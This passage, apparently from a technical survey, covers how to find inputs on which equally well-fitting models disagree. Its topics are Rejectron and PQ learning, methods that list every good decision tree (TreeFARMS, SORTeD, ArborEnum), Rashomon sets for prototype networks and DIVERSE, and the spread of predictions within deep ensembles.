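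One way to shrink the class is to limit the size of the networks, though the ridge argument shows how tight that limit must be. Another is to limit their weights, which limits how steeply the score can change. The ridge may have to rise from 0 to 1 within a tiny distance, which would take large weights.

A limit on steepness works only together with a margin, a minimum score on the training examples. Otherwise a network could meet the limit by shrinking all its scores, which would leave its labels unchanged. Suppose every training cow must score at least 1 and every training camel at most $-1$, and the score may change by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Then the score cannot fall below zero within a distance of $1/L$ of a training cow, or rise above zero within that distance of a training camel. If any function meets these requirements, the region where such functions disagree consists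 of all inputs farther than $1/L$ from every training example, because the score there can have either sign. For networks that obey the same limits, the region can be smaller but not larger.

For the two training points at 0.2 and 0.6, the smallest possible $L$ is 5, which leaves 20% of the inputs between 0 and 1 ambiguous. At $L = 10$ the share is 60%, and at $L = 50$ it is 92%. The data do not determine which limit is right, so the user has to choose one. In this class, inputs are ambiguous only because they are far from the training data. If distance means the difference between pixels, a new photograph of a cow on grass may be as far from the training photographs as one of a cow in a desert.

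With a prior, one can ask how much probability falls on functions that fit the data but disagree on the input. The ridge functions may have too little to matter. The answer is only as reliable as the prior, just as it was only as reliable as the assumed limit on steepness. If the models are restricted to small decision trees, a program can list every good one, so there is no need to search for those that disagree.

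### When a search for a dissenter fails

Suppose someone adds one photograph with the opposite label to the training set, trains a large network and fails to fit every example. If the network has enough spare units, the ridge construction shows that some choice of weights fits them all, so the failure must come from the training method, for example from too few steps or a loss function that works badly for this purpose. A successful fit is equally uninformative about the version space, because it only confirms that a large network can memorise one more label.

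Finding two functions in a restricted class that fit the training data but disagree on $x$ proves that $x$ is ambiguous, and anyone can verify this by running both functions on the training set and on $x$. If the search finds no such pair and was exact, then all functions in the class that fit the data agree on $x$. A failed search by gradient descent doesn't prove this, because gradient descent isn't an exact search. In general, there is also no comparably quick way to verify that no such pair exists.

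Knowing how much the loss must rise for a network to disagree on an input can be more informative than knowing whether such a network exists. To measure this rise, a user could replace the training error in the error-tolerant test with a loss that includes a penalty on large weights, then compare the rise for the input in question with the rise for held-out inputs with known labels. If flipping the label raises the loss much less than it does for the held-out inputs, the training data constrain the label only weakly under that penalty. The measured rise is only an upper limit, since a better optimiser might find a network that disagrees at a lower loss.

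### Searching for dissent on many inputs at once

A system can tolerate some disagreement if it only needs a low error rate. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) uses this to obtain a guarantee from an exact training oracle, which returns a function with the fewest possible errors on any labelled dataset. In the paper's task, called PQ learning, the learner receives labelled examples from a training distribution $P$ and unlabelled inputs from a test distribution $Q$, which may differ from $P$ in any way. The learner may abstain, but with high probability it must both give wrong answers on only a small share of inputs from $Q$ and abstain on only a small share of inputs from $P$. There is no fixed limit on abstentions under $Q$, because the test inputs may be nothing like the training data.

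The algorithm, Rejectron, first trains a classifier $h$, then looks for a function $c$ in the class that agrees with $h$ on all the training examples and disagrees with it on as many test inputs as possible. This takes one call to the oracle, on a dataset that contains each of the $n$ training examples $n + 1$ times and each of the $n$ test inputs once, with the opposite of $h$'s label. A mistake on one training example therefore counts for more than mistakes on all the test inputs, so the resulting function must fit the training data. Rejectron abstains wherever $c$ and $h$ differ and repeats the search on the remaining inputs. It stops when the best $c$ disagrees with $h$ on at most a share $\epsilon$ of the test inputs. Each round of rejection removes more than that share, so there are fewer than $1/\epsilon$ of them.

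The true function fits the training data, so it is always a candidate for $c$. It disagrees with $h$ wherever $h$ is wrong, so the search could not have stopped if $h$ were wrong on more than $\epsilon$ of the test inputs it still answers.

For example, suppose the class contains only five classifiers, each using one of the five features that always agree in training. The test set contains each of the 30 unseen combinations once, and $\epsilon$ is 10%. Rejectron starts with one of these classifiers. A second classifier disagrees with it on 16 combinations, a third on 8 of the remaining 14, and a fourth on 4 of the remaining 6. The fifth would disagree on the last 2, but these make up only 6.7% of the test set, so the search stops without covering the whole region of disagreement. If the true function uses the fifth feature, Rejectron classifies both of these combinations incorrectly, which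 is within the permitted error.

The guarantee for future inputs depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the class, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. With $n$ labelled and $n$ unlabelled examples, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, Rejectron abstains on at most a share $\epsilon^{*}$ of inputs from $P$ and is wrong on at most $2\epsilon^{*}$ of inputs from $Q$, where

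$$\epsilon^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{8d \ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8 \ln (16/\delta)}{n}.$$

With VC dimension $d = 10$, $n = 100{,}000$ examples of each kind and $\delta = 5\%$, the limits are about 10% for abstentions and 20% for errors. When $d$ is as large as $n$, the formula gives limits above 100%, which guarantee nothing. For example, if a network can fit any labels on the training and test inputs together, the first $c$ would disagree with $h$ on every new test input, and Rejectron would abstain on all of them, including the ordinary cows on grass.

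The proof also requires an exact oracle. If gradient descent replaces it and misses the true function, Rejectron can stop too early without any sign that it has. The true function must also belong to the class. If the best function in the class has an error rate of up to $\eta$ on both distributions, no method can guarantee that the error and abstention rates both stay below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$, which is 5% for $\eta = 2\%$.

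The experiments in *Beyond Perturbations* test a simpler idea. A neural network and a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) learned to recognise eight lower-case handwritten letters. Another model learned to tell training images from test images, and the system abstained on images that looked like test data. It worked well on a test set in which half of the letters were capitals. It also worked on a test set in which an adversary had repeated misclassified letters thousands of times. SelectiveNet, an existing method that learns when to abstain without using test inputs, had an error rate of 77% on that second set. These results show that unlabelled test inputs are valuable, but none of the experiments trained a dissenting network.

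### Can a learner avoid the exact oracle?

In *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) replace Rejectron's oracle with a weaker one, called a reliable learner, which only has to avoid one kind of error, such as false positives. They prove that PQ learning and reliable learning are equally hard, up to polynomial factors. PQ learning appears to be harder than ordinary learning without noise and easier than learning with arbitrary noise.

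Even simple classes are difficult by this standard. A conjunction outputs 1 only if every feature in some chosen set is 1. Kalai and Kanade note that a fast PQ learner for conjunctions would also solve the long-standing open problem of learning functions that output 1 if at least one of several conjunctions does. Yet the two-label test is easy for conjunctions. One can find out whether any conjunction fits by taking all the features that equal 1 in every positive example and checking whether their conjunction rejects every negative example.

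The difference comes from the limit on abstentions. A learner could run the two-label test on each input and abstain wherever the functions that fit the data disagree, but it might then abstain far too often. Kivinen showed in 1990 that a learner that never errs and rarely abstains can need exponentially many examples, even for rectangles and even when the training and test data come from the same distribution. To abstain less, the learner must find functions that dissent on many inputs at once, which is the difficult step.

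Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, relax the task by letting the learner reject the whole test set. If the learner accepts, its error on the test distribution must be low, and it must accept with high probability when the test and training distributions are the same. Their algorithms are efficient and need no training oracle, but they work only for particular classes and training distributions. One algorithm learns halfspaces, which label an input by which side of a flat boundary it lies on. It estimates the boundary precisely from the training data, then checks that few test inputs fall where the remaining uncertainty could change the label. This works when the boundary passes through the origin and the training inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. For other boundaries, the same method can need exponentially many examples, because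 a halfspace that gives nearly every training input the same label leaves its boundary almost undetermined. Also comparing the averages and higher moments of the two distributions reduces the running time to $d^{O(\log 1/\epsilon)}$, where $d$ is now the dimension of the inputs.

Assumptions about the training distribution are necessary. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that without them, rejecting whole test sets is as hard as PQ learning. A learner that rejects a test set has found some way it differs from the training data. Their algorithm amplifies this difference until it can divide the inputs into regions where the learner accepts, regions with mostly test inputs and regions with mostly training inputs. It then abstains on the mostly-test regions. The known hardness of PQ learning for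 halfspaces therefore also applies to learners that reject whole test sets, even when all the data lie well away from the boundary.

A halfspace is the function that a single threshold unit computes. Larger networks can also compute halfspaces, so a method that worked for every function of a larger network would work for halfspaces too. The problem is therefore at least as hard for larger networks. Klivans and colleagues avoid this difficulty by letting the learner, before it sees the test set, request labels for inputs it chooses. They use these requests to give an efficient PQ learner for halfspaces that makes no assumptions about either distribution.

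## What do model classes whose good models can all be listed reveal?

A program can list every good small decision tree, so researchers can run an ordinary training method many times and count how many of those trees it finds.

A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no tests on its features, and each path through the tests ends in a leaf that holds a label. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, introduced TreeFARMS, the first program to list the complete Rashomon set of such trees on real datasets. It scores a tree $t$ by

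$$\mathrm{Obj}(t) = \text{share of training examples misclassified} + \lambda H_t,$$

where $H_t$ is the number of leaves and $\lambda$ is a penalty for each leaf. The Rashomon set contains every tree whose objective is at most $\theta = (1+\epsilon)$ times the best one. At $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra leaf pays for itself only if it corrects at least 1% of the training examples.

The penalty on leaves keeps the list short. In the example where five features always equal the label in training, suppose each label has equally many examples and $\lambda = 0.01$. A tree that tests one feature makes no errors and has two leaves, so it scores 0.02. A single leaf scores 0.51, and any tree with three or more leaves scores at least 0.03. With a tolerance of 10%, the limit is 0.022, so the list has only five trees, one per feature, out of more than a billion functions that fit. The function that outputs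 1 only if all five features are 1 needs six leaves, so it is not on the list.

### How TreeFARMS lists every good tree

Only ten binary features allow more than $9 \times 10^{20}$ trees of depth at most four. TreeFARMS therefore builds trees piece by piece and discards any partial tree that cannot be completed into a good enough one.

Suppose the best objective is 0.30 and the tolerance is 10%, so the limit is 0.33. A partial tree has three leaves, each penalized by $\lambda = 0.01$, and the leaves that it will not split further already misclassify 31% of the examples. Even if the rest of the tree makes no errors, the objective is at least $0.31 + 0.03 = 0.34$, so TreeFARMS can discard this partial tree and every tree that would grow from it. A second, tighter bound also counts the unavoidable errors in the unfinished leaves, which occur because every tree must misclassify some examples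 when their features are identical but their labels differ.

TreeFARMS also works out the good subtrees for each set of examples only once and reuses them, because the subtrees possible below a node depend only on which examples reach it. For example, testing age and then prior convictions sends the same people to a node as testing the two in the opposite order.

TreeFARMS saves memory by grouping trees that have the same objective. In a small example by Xin and colleagues, the left half of a tree has five possible subtrees but only three distinct objectives (0.30 for one subtree, 0.20 for two and 0.10 for two). The right half has three possible subtrees and two objectives (0.20 for one and 0.10 for two). The halves combine into 15 trees, but TreeFARMS needs to check only six sums against the limit of 0.40. Only $0.30 + 0.20$ exceeds it. TreeFARMS stores the other 14 trees in three groups,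 as references to their subtrees, without writing out each tree. On COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, a penalty of 0.005 and a tolerance of 15% give about $10^{12}$ good trees. These are too many to store individually in memory, but a user can still draw from them uniformly at random using the compact form.

### How many good trees does ordinary training find?

Xin and colleagues gave four other methods about the same running time as TreeFARMS and counted the good trees each found. A random forest trains each tree on a random resample of the data and considers a random subset of the features at each split. CART, also run on resamples, chooses splits one at a time, each for its immediate benefit. The third method found the optimal tree for each of many resamples, and the fourth, BART, drew trees from a Bayesian posterior.

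The table shows the most successful of the four on six datasets, at a tolerance of 10%. The counts are the published rates per second multiplied by the running times.

| Dataset | Time for the full list | Good trees | Found by the best sampler | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monk2 | 46 seconds | 106 million | 14 | 0.00001% |
| Expensive Restaurant | 5 minutes | 440 million | 7,800 | 0.002% |
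| Bar | 4 minutes | 5.1 million | 1,300 | 0.03% |
| COMPAS | 3 seconds | 265,000 | 206 | 0.08% |
| Car Evaluation | 3 minutes | 21,000 | 150 | 0.7% |
| FICO | 64 minutes | 81,000 | 12,400 | 15% |

The random forest was the best sampler on four of these datasets, but it found practically no good trees on Monk2. The shares were tiny except on FICO, a credit-risk dataset. In another dataset, of votes in the US Congress, only one tree was good enough, and three of the four samplers found it.

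The samplers failed partly because they kept producing the same trees. In 46 seconds on Monk2, BART produced only 488 distinct trees. Most of the distinct trees were not good enough to count either, partly because the methods have different goals. CART and random forests do not directly minimise the penalised objective, and a tree that is optimal for a resample may not be good for the full dataset. The comparison therefore shows that these training procedures reach some good trees far more often than others, and that running them for longer is a slow way to find the rest. It doesn't show that randomness is a bad way to explore a Rashomon set in general. Xin and colleagues conclude that such methods find "at best a tiny sliver" of the set, and add that they could not have known this without the full list. On COMPAS, for example, someone with only the 206 good trees would have had no reason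 to suspect that there were 265,000.

Although the 206 trees are a small share of those listed, they may still capture much of the disagreement among them, because many of the listed trees probably make nearly the same predictions. The counts don't measure how much of the disagreement the 206 trees capture.

Duplicates also matter when all the listed trees vote. Nguyen, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *REALITrees*, used the full list as a committee to choose which examples a person should label next, picking those on which the vote was most evenly split. They found that slight variants of one tree can dominate an equal vote, so they gave more weight to trees with a lower objective. They deliberately kept the duplicates, so two versions of a tree with the same objective still get a vote each, because they regarded many good versions of a tree as evidence for it.

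Nguyen and colleagues' committee did better than random forests, particularly with moderately noisy labels. One test had 20 binary features, and the label depended only on whether the first two differed. Neither feature predicts the label by itself, so trees that consider random subsets of features often miss the pattern. They designed this test to be hard for random forests, but they also compared the methods on 20 real datasets.

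### Which features do all good trees need?

A full list also gives the exact range of how much good models rely on each feature. Xin and colleagues measured a tree's reliance on a feature by swapping the feature's values between examples and recording how much the error rose. The minimum and maximum over the list show whether good trees must use the feature or merely can. In the Bar dataset, on whether drivers accept a coupon for a bar, every good tree relies heavily on how often the person goes to bars. In COMPAS, some good trees rely heavily on the number of prior offences. An ensemble can only suggest such a range, because its members might all rely on the same feature even when others would work.

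The good trees on Monk2 also start from many different features, rather than nearly all testing the most informative one first. The ten best trees have quite different structures.

Computing these ranges does not always require the whole list. Xin and colleagues found that uniform random samples of 25% of the trees usually gave nearly the same ranges, and often 1% or 5% was enough. However, ordinary training does not sample uniformly from the Rashomon set.

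### Listing the best trees first

TreeFARMS does not produce trees in order of quality, so if it runs out of time, the best trees may be missing. Users must also choose the tolerance in advance, and setting it slightly too high can produce billions of trees. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) solved both problems by listing trees from best to worst.

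Their program, SORTeD, keeps a sorted list of subtrees for each side of a split. Suppose the best two on the left score 0.10 and 0.40, and the best two on the right score 0.10 and 0.32, where lower is better. The best combination scores 0.20. The next best must replace one subtree with its runner-up, which gives 0.50 if the left is replaced and 0.42 if the right is. SORTeD outputs the tree that scores 0.42, keeps the other in a queue, and computes further subtrees only when it needs them. Because it outputs trees in order, users can stop at any time and have the best ones, with none skipped.

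Arslan and colleagues also added a fast routine for trees of depth two, which uses counts of how often pairs of features occur together. On 30 benchmark datasets, SORTeD produced complete sets of good trees up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS and used up to ten times less memory. When Arslan and colleagues repeated the comparison with sampling for trees that predict numbers, the samplers again found orders of magnitude fewer good trees.

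With the ordered list, researchers can check how much a shorter list misses. Arslan and colleagues ranked features by how much worse the best trees perform without them, first using the top 10,000 trees and then the top 100. The five most important features in the two rankings overlapped by at least 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, on 26 of 29 datasets. When only the single best tree was used instead of the top 100, this held for 19. The full rankings agreed less, with a rank correlation of at least 0.7 on 17 datasets for the top 100 and on 5 for the single best tree. The best 100 trees were therefore usually enough to find the main features.

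### A complete list of the wrong class

Both programs accept only yes-or-no features, so users must first convert a number such as age into a few tests, such as whether a person is under 23 or under 26. The list can then be complete for the chosen cut-offs but miss good trees that use other ones.

*ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) removes this limitation with a program that considers every possible cut-off. Its main shortcut relies on the order of the numbers. Suppose a tree's score is its errors plus leaf penalties, the limit is 75, and the best tree that starts with a certain cut-off scores 85. Moving the cut-off past 8 examples sends only those 8 to the other side, so it can lower the score by at most 8, to 77. That is still over the limit, so the program can discard every cut-off that close without testing it. A cut-off 12 examples away might lower the score to 73, so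 it stays in the search.

On a bicycle-rental dataset with 279 possible cut-offs, ArborEnum listed the exact set of good trees in 23 minutes. SORTeD needed 24 hours, and TreeFARMS did not finish within the limits of 100 hours and 128 GB of memory. ArborEnum's exact version also failed on the largest datasets, one of which had 1.5 million possible cut-offs. A version that estimates the objective values of subtrees finished there in about three minutes. Across 20 datasets and three leaf penalties, this version found on average at least 94.5% of the good trees, compared with the best method that finished.

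Heile and colleagues then measured what coarse cut-offs miss on eight datasets. They started with few or no cut-offs for the numerical features, added more in stages, and counted the good trees, the features that appear in them, and the examples on which they disagree. Coarse cut-offs missed some of each. The important features usually appeared early, although on some datasets new ones kept appearing late. The number of examples with disagreement took longer to level off, and the number of trees took longest. The counts of features, examples and trees roughly correspond to feature, pointwise and functional coverage, so an analysis that has found all the important features may still miss much of the disagreement.

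### Certifying one decision without a list

A list of trees contains far more than is needed to answer a question about a single input. Bonasera and Pisinger (2026), in *Largest Rashomon sets of decision trees for robust contextual optimization*, study decisions such as how much food a restaurant should order for tomorrow. A tree affects this decision only through the past days that fall in the same leaf as tomorrow. Millions of trees may put the same days in that leaf, and they all lead to the same decision.

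For any such group of days, the program finds the lowest-loss tree that produces it. It fixes the tests that lead to tomorrow's leaf and optimises each of the other branches separately. The difference between this tree's loss and the best tree's loss is the smallest tolerance at which that group has to be considered. This method solves the error-tolerant version of the two-label test exactly and extends it from labels to groups of examples. The program then looks for the order quantity that meets the restaurant's targets under the widest tolerance, adding a group of days only when the current order would fail on it.

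On real restaurant data, the resulting orders tolerated 17.6% more excess loss on average than orders based on the single best tree. The average of the worst 10% of costs fell by 8.3%, while the mean cost did not change significantly. The method can guarantee that a decision is safe under every tree within a tolerance, which is impossible with only a sample of trees.

### What replaces the list for neural networks

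All these methods depend on the way a tree divides the data. After a split, the two groups of examples no longer affect each other, so a program can solve them separately and add up the losses. In a neural network, changing one weight can affect the output on every example, so there are no independent parts to solve and reuse. Because of this, and because exact training is hard, researchers have searched smaller families of networks or settled for samples.

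One approach freezes most of the network. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, work with image classifiers that compare parts of a photograph with learned examples, called prototypes. A final layer turns the similarities into a classification. They call the full Rashomon set of these networks intractable, so they keep the image-processing layers and the prototypes fixed and vary only the weights $w$ of the final layer. The loss is then convex, with a single lowest value at the best weights $w^*$. Near that point it is approximately quadratic, so the good weights form an ellipsoid:

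$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w - w^{*})^{\top} H (w - w^{*}) \leq \theta - \ell(w^{*}).$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, $\theta$ is the highest loss allowed, and the matrix $H$ describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. With 200 classes and ten prototypes for each, $H$ would have 160 billion entries. Donnelly and colleagues reduce this to 4 million by letting each prototype count as evidence only for its own class.

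The ellipsoid contains infinitely many networks, but some properties of all of them can be checked quickly. For example, the classifier can do without a certain prototype if the ellipsoid contains a point where that prototype's weight is zero. If there is no such point, every good final layer needs the prototype, up to the error of the approximation. Computing the ellipsoid took under 20 minutes for each of the 18 combinations of dataset and network tested, and accuracy on test images held up as up to 100 prototypes were removed.

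This answers the feature question only for features that the frozen layers already extract. If all the prototypes in a cow and camel classifier are patches of grass and sand, the ellipsoid contains no network that uses the animal, however large the tolerance. Donnelly and colleagues can add prototypes from other patches of the training photographs, but those patches still pass through the same frozen layers.

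*Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* uses networks that estimate named concepts from an image, then use those concepts to classify it. It reports "concept coverage", the number of different concepts that appear among the ten most important ones for each good model. Five good models all recognised beavers but relied on different mixtures of physical traits, behaviour and surroundings. Concept coverage is close to feature coverage, but without dividing by the number of features that exist.

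### Searching around a trained network

*DIVERSE* (Eerlings, Zoomers and colleagues, 2026) describes two older ways to find alternatives near a trained network. Adversarial weight perturbation adjusts the weights to change the network's answer on one input while preserving its overall accuracy. It is slower than retraining because it needs a separate optimisation for each combination of input and class, or up to 100,000 optimisations for 10,000 images and ten classes. Dropout sampling switches off random units and keeps the resulting networks that remain accurate enough. It is fast and needs no training, but it produces limited diversity and gives the user little control over it.

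DIVERSE, which Eerlings and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, searches more deliberately. It leaves the trained weights unchanged and inserts extra layers that rescale and shift the signals inside the network. A short list of numbers, $z$, controls all of these layers through fixed random connections. When every number in $z$ is zero, the network behaves as before. An evolutionary algorithm tries many values of $z$, keeps the better ones and samples new candidates around them. It scores each candidate by

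$$F(z) = \mathrm{Div}(z)\cdot \exp\left(-\frac{\Delta(z)^2}{2\epsilon^2}\right).$$

$\mathrm{Div}(z)$ measures how much the candidate disagrees with the original network, weighting predicted labels and probabilities equally. $\Delta(z)$ is the relative change in training loss. A candidate whose loss rises by $\epsilon$ keeps 61% of its score, and one whose loss rises by $3\epsilon$ keeps about 1%. At the end, only candidates within the tolerance on separate validation data count as members.

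Eerlings and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, chest X-rays and small photographs. It needed less computation than retraining and produced comparable diversity, which was usually greater than that from dropout sampling.

The score has two drawbacks as a guide to coverage. It rewards new networks for disagreeing with the original but not with each other, so the search can return many copies of the same alternative. It also measures disagreement only on the training inputs. A classifier of animals and a classifier of backgrounds give the same label to every training photograph of cows and camels, so switching from one to the other doesn't increase label disagreement. Differences in their probabilities could still help the search, but the score doesn't measure disagreement on photographs of cows in deserts, which the two classifiers would label differently.

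In *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability*, Li, Barnard and Deng explicitly aim for a small sample. They argue that a sampler should work with any model and loss, and should return a few good models whose explanations differ.

### The empirical Rashomon set

All of these searches produce a finite pool of $m$ candidates, $H^m$, and the near-optimal ones form the empirical Rashomon set:

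$$R^m_\epsilon = \{f \in H^m : L(f) \leq L(f_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \epsilon\},$$

where $f_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original network. The term also has an older meaning. In *DIVINE* (2021), it refers to every model in the class whose average training loss is within the tolerance, so "empirical" refers to the data and not to a pool of candidates. The two sets can differ enormously. For the random forest on COMPAS, the pool version contains about 200 trees, while the older definition gives all 265,000.

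Eerlings and colleagues write that the pool version approaches the full set as $m$ grows. This holds only if the search can reach every part of the full set. DIVERSE can reach only the functions that some value of $z$ produces from one trained network, and adding candidates does not extend that family.

The size of an empirical set depends on the search as well as the problem. Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 networks, varying one source of randomness at a time. Varying the starting weights often left fewer networks within the tolerance, but those networks disagreed more. Varying the order of the data or the units that dropout switched off generally gave larger sets whose members agreed more. Each comparison used the same dataset and network architecture, so the differences come from how the pools were built.

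For networks, even the share of good models found has no obvious meaning, because reordering the hidden units gives different weights but the same function, and tiny changes to the weights give infinitely many more networks. The percentages for trees therefore cannot be used as estimates for deep ensembles. Disagreement between two good networks still proves that an input is ambiguous, as it does for trees. A list of trees made with coarse cut-offs is complete only for those cut-offs, just as the ellipsoid covers only one set of frozen layers. Heile and colleagues could add cut-offs until nothing was missing. The equivalent step for prototype networks is to unfreeze the earlier layers, which brings back the problem that Donnelly and colleagues call intractable.

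## How much do independently trained networks disagree?

A deep ensemble contains whichever functions its training runs reach, without searching for others that fit the data. Its members start from different weights and are trained on the examples in different random orders, as *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) explains. If the runs still end in similar functions, the members' outputs stay close together even where all of them are wrong.

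### Two measures of disagreement

The disagreement rate of two classifiers is the share of $N$ inputs to which they give different labels:

$$\frac{1}{N}\,\bigl|\{n : f_1(x_n) \neq f_2(x_n)\}\bigr|.$$

This measure does not reflect confidence. Two members count as disagreeing if they give "cow" probabilities of 51% and 49%, but as agreeing if they give 51% and 99%.

Mutual information uses the probabilities themselves. If member $m$ of an ensemble of $M$ outputs the probabilities $p_m$, and $\bar p$ is their average, then

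$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m),$$

where the entropy $H$ measures how uncertain a prediction is. Suppose one member gives "cow" a probability of 90% and another gives it 10%. Their average is 50%, which has an entropy of 0.693 (using natural logarithms), while each member's own prediction has an entropy of 0.325. The mutual information is the difference, 0.368. If both members output 50%, the average is the same but the mutual information is zero, because all the uncertainty is inside the members.

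On ordinary test data, accuracy limits how much ensemble members can disagree. Two networks that each classify 90% of images correctly can give different labels on at most 20% of them. With ten classes and independent errors, they would differ on about 19%.

### Separate runs reach different functions

*Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) made the early case for combining independently trained networks. It used image classifiers with test accuracies of 64% to 90% on CIFAR-10, and compared networks from separate runs with snapshots from a single run and with variants made by changing the weights of one trained network. The snapshots and variants gave similar predictions, even when the variants' weights were far from the original. Networks from separate runs differed much more at comparable accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, which are outside the CIFAR-10 classes,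 a measure of disagreement based on mutual information was 0.384 for separate runs, 0.153 for snapshots from one run and between 0.034 and 0.155 for the variants.

Fort and colleagues also separated the two sources of randomness, the starting weights and the order of the data. The starting weights contributed more, although the order mattered more at high learning rates. With both fixed, repeated runs on a graphics processor still gave slightly different predictions, while runs on Google's TPU chips gave identical ones.

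These results help explain why separate runs make a better ensemble than variants of one network. But they compare separate runs with variants from a single run, not with all the functions that fit the data. Even separately trained networks disagreed less than networks with independent errors would. Ensemble members can also disagree often and still have low feature coverage.

### What the spread of an ensemble measures

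Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, analysed a simplified network in which only the last layer learns. Its output is

$$h(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \theta_i\,\phi(\omega_i, x),$$

where the $D$ hidden units have random weights $\omega_i$ that stay fixed, and training sets only the output weights $\theta_i$. When there are more hidden units than training examples, infinitely many choices of $\theta$ fit the data exactly. Gradient descent that starts from $\theta = 0$ finds the one with the smallest squared length. Each ensemble member draws its own hidden units but trains on the same data, so all the members fit perfectly and differ only in their random features.

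As such a network gets wider, the randomness of its hidden units averages out, and its predictions approach a fixed function $h_\infty$. A finite-width member's prediction is $h_\infty(x)$ plus a deviation that depends on its randomly drawn units. Dern and colleagues prove that these deviations average to zero, so an infinite ensemble of finite networks makes exactly the same predictions as a single infinitely wide network. Earlier proofs assumed that the features behave like independent Gaussian variables, but this one needs only milder conditions, such as features without extreme outliers.

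It follows that the variance among members is

$$\mathrm{Var}[h(x)] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(h(x) - h_\infty(x))^2\bigr],$$

which is how far a member's prediction would move, on average, if the network became infinitely wide. This need not match the range of answers that other well-fitting functions would give. With Gaussian features and $N$ training examples, the variance is proportional to

$$\frac{r^2(x)}{D - N - 1},$$

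where $r^2(x)$ is a standard Bayesian measure of how little the training data constrain the prediction at $x$. With six examples, increasing the width from 200 to 2,000 units cuts the variance to about a tenth, although the data are exactly as ambiguous as before. With other features, the variance may not even be proportional to $r^2(x)$. In experiments with random ReLU features, the two differed substantially.

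The theorem covers regression with little or no penalty on large weights, but real networks also train their hidden layers, so Dern and colleagues tested fully trained networks on 12,000 examples of California house prices. Ensembles of large networks made predictions close to those of one much larger network, and had about the same error as a single network with the same total number of parameters.

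Random starting weights can produce spread even if all members have the same features. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, shows this for linear models with more weights than training examples. Training changes the weights only in the directions that the data constrain and leaves the rest at their starting values. If the starting weights have standard deviation $\alpha$, the variance among members at an input $x$ is

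$$\alpha^2\,\lVert P x\rVert^2,$$

where $Px$ is the part of $x$ that lies in the unconstrained directions. In simulations with 60 weights, 20 examples and 256 members, the formula had a median error of 1.9%.

Applying the formula to the cows and camels shows how much depends on $\alpha$. Let the animal be $+1$ for a cow and $-1$ for a camel, and let the background be $+2$ for grass and $-2$ for sand. The background has larger values because it fills more of the photograph. The score is $w_1 \cdot \text{animal} + w_2 \cdot \text{background}$. Training requires a score of $+1$ for every cow on grass and $-1$ for every camel on sand, so all weights with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 1$ fit. Gradient descent starting from zero reaches $w_1 = 0.2$ and $w_2 = 0.4$. With these weights, a cow on sand scores $-0.6$ and is classified as a camel.

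With $\alpha = 0.01$, the members' scores for that photograph have a standard deviation of 0.018, so practically every member outputs "camel". The weights $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$, which use only the animal, fit just as well but give a score of $+1$, almost 90 standard deviations away. With $\alpha = 1$, about 37% of the members output "cow". The data and the version space are the same in both cases, so the difference in disagreement comes entirely from $\alpha$, a setting of the training procedure.

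### Disagreement shrinks in wider networks

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) looked for a similar effect in classifiers. The first experiment split 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into equal groups, averaged the predictions within each group and compared the averages. As the groups grew from one network to twelve, the mutual information between them on house-number photographs fell sharply, and it slowly became worse at distinguishing those photographs from CIFAR-10 images. The mutual information fell because the averages of larger groups lie closer together. The 24 networks disagree as much as before, but more of their disagreement is now within the groups, where comparing averages cannot detect it.

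Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network internally averages over many parts that would disagree if they predicted separately. To test this, Kirsch trained ten-member ensembles of small networks of different widths on handwritten digits. As width increased, accuracy stayed about the same, but mutual information fell on ordinary digits, ambiguous digits and pictures of clothing. Kirsch then learned masks that selected ten different sub-networks from a single member of the widest ensemble. These sub-networks had nearly as much mutual information as ten separately trained networks of the same width.

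The experiments are consistent with the hypothesis but do not prove it, and Kirsch acknowledges other possible explanations. One comes from the theory of infinitely wide networks, where all starting weights lead to the same final function under suitable conditions. Members might then agree because training makes them converge to the same function, whether or not each one contains a hidden ensemble. Kirsch thinks the two ideas may be related but calls the connection speculative.

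In these tests, wider networks disagreed less but were slightly better at separating digits from clothing. This is possible because the ranking of inputs can stay the same when all the disagreement values shrink. But a fixed threshold chosen for a narrow network would flag fewer inputs in a wide one. Kirsch also notes that an earlier study by Fellaji and Pennerath found that detection got significantly worse for similar networks trained on CIFAR-10.

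### Rewarding diversity on the training data

One could try to increase disagreement by rewarding it during training. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues tried this in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023), a study of 574 ensembles, most with four members. They added a term to the loss that either rewarded or penalised differences between the members' predictions on the training examples.

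| Change to training | Ensembles of small networks | Ensembles of large networks |
|---|---|---|
| Reward diversity | 73% of 86 improved | 61% of 134 got worse, 29% showed no significant change |
| Penalise diversity | 56% of 82 got worse | 74% of 149 did about as well or better |

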